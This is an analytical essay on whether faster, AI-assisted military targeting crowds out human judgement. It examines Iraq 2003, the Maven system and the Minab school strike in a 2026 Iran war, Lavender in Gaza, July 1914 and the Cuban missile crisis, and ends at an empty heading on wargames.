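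The more serious failure of judgement was that commanders continued the leadership strikes throughout major combat, which Human Rights Watch blames partly on slow damage assessment. A senior official at the command running the war said that assessment "can't keep up" with a moving battlefield. This comes close to crowding out, since lower-level decisions came faster than the evidence commanders needed to reconsider the whole practice.

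But delay alone does not explain fifty failures. Fifty strikes in thirty days is about one every 14 hours, so if each assessment had taken three days, commanders would have known about ten failures by the fifteenth strike. In practice they could not always tell whether a strike had failed. After the al-Mansur strike, Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff said they had "essentially a hole in the ground" and no firm knowledge of who had been there. Some leaders also valued the strikes for other reasons. One said they showed American "resolve and capabilities", which a strike could do even if it missed the person targeted.

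Senior approval did little to restrain strikes either. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly had to authorise any strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, writes that commanders requested this approval at least fifty times and were never refused. This record may understate the scrutiny that strikes received, because an official told Human Rights Watch that planners had dropped or modified many risky targets earlier in the process.

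Other fast strikes went better. Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths directly caused by air attacks on Iraqi forces in the field, apart from those involving cluster bombs. It also judged that reviews of targets planned in advance had mostly worked well. Unlike both of these groups, the leadership strikes combined poor intelligence with crowded surroundings, so we cannot isolate the effect of speed from their record. A fast campaign can also correct its mistakes. In 1999, after American aircraft attacked civilian convoys they had mistaken for military ones, NATO identified what had gone wrong and changed its rules of engagement, which govern when forces may attack, while the war was still on.

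Fast targeting can also help forces act efficiently on a mistaken premise. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions in Iraq, 102 were against weapons of mass destruction, and American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of them. Some of these missions may have hit missiles that could have carried such weapons. But governments had adopted the premise well before the invasion, so the pace of the air war cannot have caused their mistake.

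### The Patriot crews

During the same invasion, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air and classifies them automatically. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) writes that the crews trusted the system's classifications over contrary human observations, and blames a combination of tempo, on-screen cues and organisational pressure.

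This is automation bias more than crowding out, because the contrary evidence was available and the crews gave it too little weight. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries more about newer systems that filter out alternatives before a commander sees them.

In the Patriot case, the higher-level judgement lies in setting the rules for firing. The Air Force's summary records 19 Iraqi surface-to-surface missile launches and 41,404 coalition sorties. If every sortie had passed one Patriot battery and the system had mistaken one aircraft in 2,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 21 false alarms, more than the number of real missiles. A crew with seconds to decide cannot work this out, but the people who write the rules can do so before the war and require a second source of identification when many friendly aircraft are flying.

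### British and American shifts

The most direct evidence about pace comes from the coalition's air operations centre. *C2 of Air and Space Power* (2014) records that early in the war the centre's directors were one-star officers from the American, British and Australian air forces. John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel, worked there as a senior offensive duty officer and later wrote a study of time-sensitive targeting that compared American-led and British-led shifts.

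*Kill Chain* reports Fyfe's finding that the British worked under more restrictive rules of engagement and that, while American leaders pressed ahead at full speed, British leaders methodically reconsidered the risks, costs and benefits before they approved a strike. Fyfe attributed the difference partly to "more reserved, conservative personalities" and thought it had "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic operation. He wrote that the British officer in charge had many times kept the operation from moving too fast. The British-led shifts had no friendly fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage.

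A pause could help. If a report arrives that a general's car is parked outside a house, one director might order the strike at once, while another might take three minutes to ask who saw the car, who else lives in the street and what the coalition would lose by waiting. Those questions would give a junior analyst an opening to mention that the report is second-hand. The analyst who telephoned about the Belgrade target might have done better with open questions like these. The effect resembles deliberate friction, a delay or extra step that an organisation adds to make people think, although the coalition mixed nationalities in the centre for other reasons.

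Fyfe's comparison is too weak to support the conclusion in *Kill Chain* that officers caught mistakes because of the delay. The stricter rules alone could have produced the clean record, because a British officer who decided in thirty seconds would still have had to reject strikes that an American could approve. The rules may also have slowed the British by giving them more to check. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the delay, someone would have to compare fast and slow directors working under the same rules.

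The shifts may also have handled different cases. Reports about leaders do not arrive evenly around the clock, and a shift with fewer strikes in crowded districts would have had fewer chances to kill civilians. If a British director declined a risky target and an American director approved it eight hours later, any civilian deaths would count against the American shift, and the British record would look better even though the total number of deaths had not fallen.

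Serious accidents were rare, so a clean record could be luck. Suppose the British led a third of the 156 time-sensitive missions, and one mission in fifty went badly wrong no matter who was in charge. The British would still have had about a 35% chance of finishing their shifts without a serious accident. The reported outcomes also leave out harm from waiting, such as a missile launcher driving away during the discussion and later firing on coalition troops.

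Fyfe's judgement still deserves some weight, because he watched the work from inside and, as an American officer, had no obvious reason to flatter the British at his own side's expense. His account makes it plausible that a calmer pace improved decisions about individual strikes. But these were lower-level decisions within a campaign that others had designed. A shift director could reject an attack on a particular house, while commanders above the centre decided whether to keep targeting Iraq's leaders from the air, and they continued through fifty failures.

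## The Maven targeting system in the 2026 war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is software meant to let twenty people do the targeting work of the 2003 air operations centre, which had a staff of almost two thousand. It had its largest test in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the count at 13,000 by the end of the first month.

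On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The wider campaign also disappointed its supporters, because in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw it, said analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such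 as transport) had licences for the Maven Smart System.

Maven first gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. With three clicks, an operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection and puts it in a queue. The target then moves across the screen through columns, one for each stage of the process, like a task on an office project board. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses from the ranking, and the target goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system. Before Maven, people did this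 with eight or nine separate systems and copied detections between them by hand.

Palantir added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Maven only in late 2024, and accounts of what they do there conflict. Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* argues that they summarise documents and answer questions, while older kinds of AI find the targets. CSIS describes a larger role, citing a former Maven official who said that they can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Another official it cites credited them with a fivefold gain in speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

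The last claim is the weakest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets, but Maven contains much besides Claude, and some reporters may have confused the two. Baker worked from public demonstrations and training material, so he could have missed classified uses. Claude also may not have been the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government, defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in court, said it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran.

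### How much faster it made targeting

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Using Maven, a cell of about twenty matched the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003. The hundredfold reduction in staff is probably overstated, because the 2003 figure is close to the staff of the whole air operations centre, and many of those people had other work, such as preparing the daily order for aircraft. An exercise also lacks a real enemy. Still, even a tenfold reduction would change how an army works.

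In 2024 the Corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That leaves 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if twenty people share the work. The pace in the war was slower, at least as measured by targets struck.

| Pace | Number an hour | Time between them | Time for each, if 20 people share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reported in 2024 | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
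| First day in Iran | 42 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First month in Iran | 18 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 66 minutes |

The last column assumes, only for comparison, that twenty people work round the clock. The real staff may have been much larger, but one strike can require several decisions, and people also have to consider targets they reject. The first month's pace was still about seventeen times what General Clark had asked for in the Kosovo war.

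Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Supporters of Maven think it improves those decisions by giving people time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who directed Project Maven in its early years, said that before such tools, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, although the gains CSIS reports are in staff numbers, speed and output.

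Whether people get more time to think depends on what the organisation does with the hours it saves. Two thousand people who spend 3% of their time on analysis do as much of it as sixty people working on it full time. If the software did all the collecting, the twenty people who replaced them could spend every hour on analysis and still do only a third as much. Cukor's percentages are rough and describe a different group of analysts, but by this arithmetic an army could automate the drudgery and still end up doing less analysis if it cut too many people.

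### What happened at Minab

The physical facts of the strike are well established. Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no country in the war except the United States is known to have. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and occupied a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the school and the base, and three public entrances opened on the school's side. A sports field was painted on the asphalt. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180.

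Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, whose early accounts conflicted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one person said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. By 11 March the New York Times was reporting a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that the data was outdated. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats this finding as evidence that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images.

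An analyst had recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A similar failure to update a database led to the Belgrade embassy strike.

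The 2019 note weakens any account that blames haste. Someone inside the system had recorded the error, and the military then had seven years to act on it, so a slower war would not have connected the two databases.

Staff shortages may have contributed. Common Dreams reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, oversaw the dismantling of efforts to reduce civilian harm. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage therefore began long before Hegseth arrived, though his cuts could have made it worse. Shanahan also said commanders had no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence.

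The role of AI is less clear. Soon after the strike, officials said an AI targeting tool was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, however, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and old satellite images. Both accounts could be true. The software may not have created the false label but may have presented it so neatly that people trusted it, which would be automation bias. Or commanders may have relied on AI by keeping fewer people to check targets, which is closer to crowding out. The full findings might show which explanation is right, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

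The military has been slow to investigate the strike on a school in Iran. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in July that the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility within a week of the strike, but leaders had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. On 7 March, President Trump said without giving evidence that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

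The pace of the war cannot explain a delay of that length, because a review by a few analysts would not have slowed the bombing. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

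### Whether speed caused the school strike

Amnesty International cites American officials who said the strikes began at 9.45 that morning, and an Iranian governor who said the school was hit at 10.45. A week of hurried approvals therefore can't explain the strike on the school. If speed did harm, it did so while the military was preparing for the war.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several former officials think the preparations were traditional. They believe the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance and kept on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Albergotti concludes that people missed small changes in photographs and overlooked publicly available information, and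 that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

His sources were partly describing the usual process, so they could not be sure that it worked that way in February. Doctrine also includes an optional procedure, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used it.

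Checking the targets would not have taken long. A ten-minute internet search on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours in total, or one long working day for twenty people. If the full list was ten times as long, the same team would have needed about two weeks. The military could have spared the staff for that, so the absence of a search seems to reflect a gap in the procedure more than a lack of time.

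But there is some evidence that time ran short. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Maven could have contributed to this indirectly. Suppose that analysts can recheck 50 old entries a day. If the air force can strike 100 targets on the first day, the analysts need two days to check them all. If software raises that to 1,000 targets, they need twenty days, even if nobody hurries any single approval. Fresh intelligence can run out in the same way as ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Maven lets artillery units fire so much faster that they will run out of shells unless the army also speeds up resupply.

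This is the most plausible way that speed could have contributed to the deaths at Minab, but it is a guess. The school might have been among the first hundred targets anyway, since its building appeared to belong to a military base.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits what is known, since the false label came from a government database. Even so, software that works as designed can pass a ten-year-old mistake to a missile crew. Better software might have stopped the mistake, for instance by comparing every entry with Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. Lewis says that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

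### Baker on the loss of disagreement

Baker agrees that people were to blame, but he means the people who designed the process. *Kill Chain* argues that the slow steps in targeting, such as meetings, reports and briefings, gave someone the chance to notice that a category no longer fitted the case. Organisations seldom admit that they depend on this discretion, because they want to appear to follow rules, so reformers can mistake it for waste and remove it. Baker writes that once the exercises had compressed the process, the disagreements stopped, and "so did everything the disagreements were doing". He quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who admires the way bees pass on what their scouts have found without weekly reports or presentations to senior leaders. Baker replies that nobody can question a signal that passes without mediation.

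This is a good account of how a faster process could silence dissent. A junior analyst can voice a doubt as an aside in a meeting, but on a board where targets move through columns, she has to stop a target that everyone else has passed. The account explains Minab less well, because the false label lasted about ten years, for most of which the military still had its slower procedures, and several reviews failed to remove it. Baker's example of the benefits of delay, the British-led shifts of 2003, is also weak, because the British worked under stricter rules.

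Baker also writes that nobody was going to search for the school "at a thousand decisions an hour". That rate was a goal for an exercise. On the first day in Iran, forces struck targets at about a twenty-fourth of it. Testing his broader claim would require knowing how often reviewers objected to targets before and after Maven. If they used to send back eight targets in a hundred and now send back one, he may be right, though better proposals would have the same effect. Slipping deliberately flawed targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch would distinguish the two explanations.

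Some retired generals are less worried, if people stay in charge. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through large amounts of data faster than people. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. But as far as anyone has reported, people were in control at Minab and still approved the target. In September, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

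### The planned strikes of June 2025

Burak Oktenli contrasts the 2026 campaign with an earlier American attack on Iran. On the night of 21 June 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired Tomahawks at a third site, Isfahan. Planners had decided years earlier which weapon suited a buried target, and had settled how many each site needed before the crews took off. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Oktenli argues that this let people exercise judgement properly, with full information and no time pressure. He writes that compressing the targeting cycle to seconds in 2026 removed the interval in which someone would have checked the data on Minab.

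Oktenli accepts the objection that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are easier to strike accurately than thousands of targets across a country, and that this explains part of the difference. But he replies that the school was not hard to identify, and that the process did not require anyone to check whether nine-year-old data was still accurate. He also agrees with a second objection, that no military can script every operation in advance. He asks only that every operation, whatever its pace, include a point at which someone validates the data and others can inspect what they did.

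That modest demand is better supported than the contrast he bases it on. If Albergotti's sources are right, planners had also chosen the compound at Minab in advance, and reviewers had a day or two to look at it again. The two operations would then differ more in how well people had studied each target than in when they made their decisions. Preparing a strike carefully also doesn't mean thinking carefully about its purpose. The planners of 2025 worked out how to hit Fordow, but the United States was at war with Iran eight months later anyway.

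Oktenli also points out that each country in a coalition can hold a "red card", the right to refuse a strike that breaks its own rules of engagement. To use it, an officer has to see the target and the evidence before the weapon is launched. If the process takes seconds, the officer still has the right but no chance to use it. This is an unusually clear example of speed cutting off dissent, although Oktenli offers it as a warning about NATO's future, not as something that happened in Iran.

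### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system is often compared with Maven, but it marks people rather than buildings or vehicles. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, despite knowing that the system was wrong about one time in ten. At that pace one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, and at that error rate about 3,700 of the people on it would be there by mistake. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

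*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) discusses Lavender in connection with automation bias. If the officers' account is accurate, a higher-level judgement was also involved. Their superiors knew the error rate and accepted it before any reviewer looked at a name, and the 20-second reviews carried out that decision. At Minab, by contrast, nobody appears to have decided that striking a school was an acceptable risk.

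### Target counts and the purpose of the war

The claim that fast targeting displaced strategy comes mainly from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. He told O'Connor that the military uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not assess whether more or faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory", that the war surprised them, and that focusing too much on the number of targets struck has damaged the country's ability to win.

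The officials in charge described the same pace as a success. Cooper said in March that AI was helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is close to Boyd's language. The administration repeatedly declared victory, but by June Turse (2026) had concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Turse is a critic of the war, but later events did little to support the official account. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son now leads the country.

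In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still unfinished. If destroying the targets had been enough to achieve its aim, that aim should have been near. The exhausted list could have prompted leaders to ask whether they had been bombing the right things, or whether bombing could achieve what they wanted at all. But commanders have run out of targets before without AI. O'Connor recalls similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and by Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan.

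Baker describes an older case in which a count became the measure of success. In the late 1960s the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through the jungle. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The programme had no measure of success other than its own output, and nobody outside it had the standing to challenge the figures. The count in Iran may be far more accurate. That would make it more persuasive, but no more relevant to how the war should end.

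If counting did displace strategy in Iran, it more likely happened through leaders' briefings, where a total that rose every day could have taken the place of the war's aim. Approving targets probably did not use up the time leaders needed to think about strategy. Cooper would have needed almost 17 hours to give each of the first day's 1,000 targets a single minute, so he must have delegated most of them or approved them in batches, and delegating leaves a commander time for larger questions.

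### The case against blaming the software

Political leaders can fight a war without a clear purpose whatever software their forces use. The United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its objectives shifted in each war. If wars with slow targeting were often also disappointing, a disappointing war with fast targeting is weak evidence that the speed did harm.

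Accounts of how the war began also suggest causes other than Maven. Raw Story's *Trump's ignored warnings, beaming applause and private fuming exposed* (2026) relays reporting that explicit warnings about attacking Iran reached Trump in time, but that he ignored them, briefly enjoyed the early success, and fumed in private when the predictions came true. *Bir otopsi* ("An autopsy"), the Turkish version of an essay by Tabatabai and Curlee, blames his campaign against the "deep state", his term for career officials he considers disloyal. If that is right, the government had weakened its sources of dissent before the war began.

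Reports say that American forces also used Claude, through another Palantir system, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That operation had a narrower, definite aim and achieved it. One raid is a poor comparison for a war, but it fits the view that a clear aim matters more than the pace of targeting.

Speed could still have affected the decision to go to war. A president who expects a thousand strikes on the first day to break the enemy has less reason to plan for the second month, and may take warnings about a long war less seriously. If so, the harm came from what leaders expected speed to achieve, before they had to make any particular decision quickly. This would explain why Feldstein found leaders surprised. But the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence, which leaders have also felt about bombers, tanks and cavalry.

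### Evidence that would link tempo to strategy

Records from before the war would be the most helpful evidence on whether Maven's speed influenced the decision to attack Iran. It did if the officials who argued for attacking cited that speed as a reason to expect a short war. If they relied on other reasons, such as the weakness of Iran's government, the software probably mattered little.

For the war itself, the best sources would be leaders' calendars, daily briefings and meeting minutes. These could show how many hours leaders spent on targets and how many on aims, whether briefings opened with the number of strikes, and how many courses of action the president was given. The dates of objections would matter too. If an official proposed negotiations in the second week and the meeting ran out of time because of target approvals, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. If the president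 rejected the proposal after an hour's discussion, crowding out was not the problem.

The shortage of targets in July offers a rough test of whether the volume of strikes had kept leaders from thinking about strategy. If it had, they should have reconsidered their strategy more seriously once there was less to strike. The war was still going on in November, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. Trump had declared victory several times by then, and a leader who has done that finds it hard to admit that the plan needs to change.

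## Time to deliberate in international crises

If faster operations leave leaders less time, this matters only if they would have used that time to reconsider. International crises offer some of the best evidence on this, because governments leave dated telegrams, minutes and sometimes recordings of what their leaders considered each day. In July 1914 the European powers had several weeks but spent little of that time looking for a settlement. In October 1962 President Kennedy had six days to deliberate in secret, and in that time he gave up the attack he had first favoured.

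### Mobilising by railway in July 1914

Most soldiers in the continental armies of 1914 were reservists, civilians who had already done their military service. To mobilise, a government called them up, armed them and sent them to the frontier by train, following timetables that staff officers had drawn up in peacetime. Germany could do this faster than Russia, and its Schlieffen Plan depended on the difference. Germany would leave few troops in the east, send most of its army against France, and turn on Russia before the Russian army was ready.

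A Russian head start would ruin this plan. Suppose Germany needs 42 days to beat France, and Russia needs 42 days to mobilise fully. If Russia starts a week early and Germany does not respond, the whole Russian army will be at the border a week before German troops can move from France to meet it. Van Evera (1984) collects statements suggesting that leaders on both sides thought a lead of one to three days would matter. General Joffre told the French cabinet that once Germany had begun preparing, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On his figures, France could have lost 30 to 36 miles by waiting for a three-day peace conference. The German plan also required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, so Germany could hardly mobilise and then wait.

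The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria blamed Serbia and sent it a harsh ultimatum on 23 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, began secret military preparations within days. Germany backed Austria until 29 July, when its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was by then offering to secure satisfaction for Austria at Serbia's expense. But Russia ordered general mobilisation later on 30 July, and by 1 August Germany and Russia were at war.

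One interpretation of these events takes its name from the historian A.J.P. Taylor's 1969 book *War by Timetable*. On this view, military schedules limited leaders' options and kept moving them toward war even when they wanted to draw back. On 1 August the Kaiser, wrongly believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole army east. General Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of so large an army, and the deployment to the west continued.

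### Did leaders know what they were starting?

Marc Trachtenberg, in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), doubts that the schedules took anyone by surprise. Russia's leaders tried to hide their early preparations, which he takes as a sign that they knew how dangerous these were. A Russian document from 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead, so some of the diplomacy in late July may have been meant to gain time for mobilisation. He thinks governments understood that mobilisation could bring on a general war and accepted the risk.

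Trachtenberg concedes that it is "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation stopped a political process that would normally have led to an agreement. But he points out that the process had started only because war had become likely. Bethmann had supported Austria for weeks because he believed Russia was bluffing, and it took a partial mobilisation to change his mind. If military preparations had moved more slowly, he might have kept his old policy for longer.

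The same military steps made leaders reconsider and then left them no time to do it, which complicates the idea that speed crowds out judgement. Leaders also wasted much of the time they had. Twenty-five days passed between the assassination and the ultimatum, yet Trachtenberg finds it "astonishing how little attention" any capital gave to the terms of a settlement during the crisis as a whole. But only Vienna and Berlin could use most of those days, because Austria hid its demands until 23 July and left the other governments only about a week to respond.

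The effect of more time depends on what Germany wanted. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk", in which he backed a local war against Serbia, hoping to split Russia and France, and accepted that it might become a continental one. A leader taking such a risk could change course when it turned out to be larger than he had thought, as Bethmann briefly did. But Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any local success because it expected to be weaker once Russia had rearmed. If Copeland is right, slower railways would have delayed the war but not prevented it.

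The timetables probably spoiled the last attempt at a settlement, but they explain much less about why Europe needed a last-minute attempt. Leaders had days or weeks to think before making the riskiest choices, including Germany's promise to support Austria. They also acted on their beliefs about speed, and Van Evera argues that they greatly overrated the advantage of attacking. The years of trench warfare that followed support his argument. A few days' delay would probably have done them less harm than they feared.

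### Kennedy's advisers in October 1962

On Sunday 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy heard the news on Tuesday morning and gathered a small group of advisers, later named the Executive Committee. He secretly taped many of their White House meetings. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the committee's recorded deliberations at 43 hours and 260,000 words. The tapes leave out some important discussions, including those at the State Department and the Saturday meeting where Kennedy made his decision, but notes and minutes of these survive.

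At the first meeting, on Tuesday morning, the advisers mostly discussed how much of Cuba to bomb. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, which gave the group a deadline. General Maxwell Taylor mentioned a naval blockade, but only as a way of keeping out new missiles after an attack had destroyed the old ones. Kennedy ended the meeting by saying "we're going to take out these missiles". He had not yet decided whether to bomb other targets as well or whether to invade.

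By that evening McNamara was presenting a blockade as an alternative to the attack. He complained that the group had not properly considered the consequences of any of its options. George Ball, the under secretary of state, said that launching a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor frightened him. Both the blockade, which Kennedy eventually chose, and the objection that most discredited an attack came up within about twelve hours of his hearing the news.

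On Wednesday Kennedy kept a campaign engagement in Connecticut while his advisers met without him. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Kennedy urging him to make clear, before the United States acted, that missile bases anywhere were open to negotiation. This proposal reframed the crisis more broadly than the blockade did, because it treated the American missiles in Turkey as part of the same problem.

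On Thursday, new photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles, which made the case for an attack look stronger. But Ball developed his objection, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, supported him. The blockade would do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, so Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, suggested combining it with a demand that the Soviets dismantle them and a threat to attack if they did not. Around midnight, President Kennedy dictated a note recording that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to a blockade.

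On Friday the Joint Chiefs of Staff still pressed for an attack, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who had leaned towards doing nothing, came to favour an air strike that day. The advisers then split into two groups, which wrote up the rival plans and criticised each other's work. On Saturday Kennedy returned early from another campaign trip, pretending to have a cold, and chose the blockade, with an air strike in reserve. On Sunday the general who would have commanded the strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on Monday evening.

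### What the extra days were worth

The tapes suggest that the advisers thought of something better than bombing almost at once and needed the other days to take it seriously, though the usual lesson is that they needed the time to think of it. When one official raised the idea late on Tuesday, it was easy to ignore because the president had already said what he was going to do. By Thursday several people had argued for it, and Thompson had repaired its main weakness. Kennedy said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first day.

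Secrecy made this possible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so he could not make a threat or an offer that demanded an answer. Congress and the public were not demanding action either. By the weekend reporters had worked out much of the story, and Kennedy had to ask newspapers to hold it back. Secrecy also kept most experts and every ally out of the discussions for most of the week, so Kennedy did not hear the objections they might have raised.

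Waiting was also risky. By Saturday American intelligence believed some of the missiles could already be fired, so McNamara's original deadline had passed. If the Soviets had intended to use them, the delay could have been disastrous.

Faster intelligence, on the other hand, would have helped. About two days passed between the flight over Cuba and Kennedy's first briefing, and software that found the missile sites in an hour could have added most of that time to his deliberations. Noticing a problem sooner gives leaders more time to deliberate, provided they do not feel obliged to act immediately.

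A good outcome in one crisis proves little about the value of deliberation. The blockade could have led to war, and nearly did the following Saturday, when Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft over Cuba. The advisers also missed the best argument against attacking, despite their long discussion. The Soviets had about 42,000 troops on the island, several times the American estimate, and nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that American officials knew almost nothing about. The advisers rejected the attack largely for other reasons.

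Kennedy had failed with much more time in April 1961. He had been in office for nearly three months when he let the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba go ahead, and it collapsed within three days. During the 1962 missile crisis, his advisers used the time they had to disagree openly and write rival plans while the decision could still be changed. The comparison suggests that time helps leaders who use it to hear objections. But Kennedy had also learned from the first failure, and two crises under one president are not enough to separate these explanations.

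### Faster machines in a wargame

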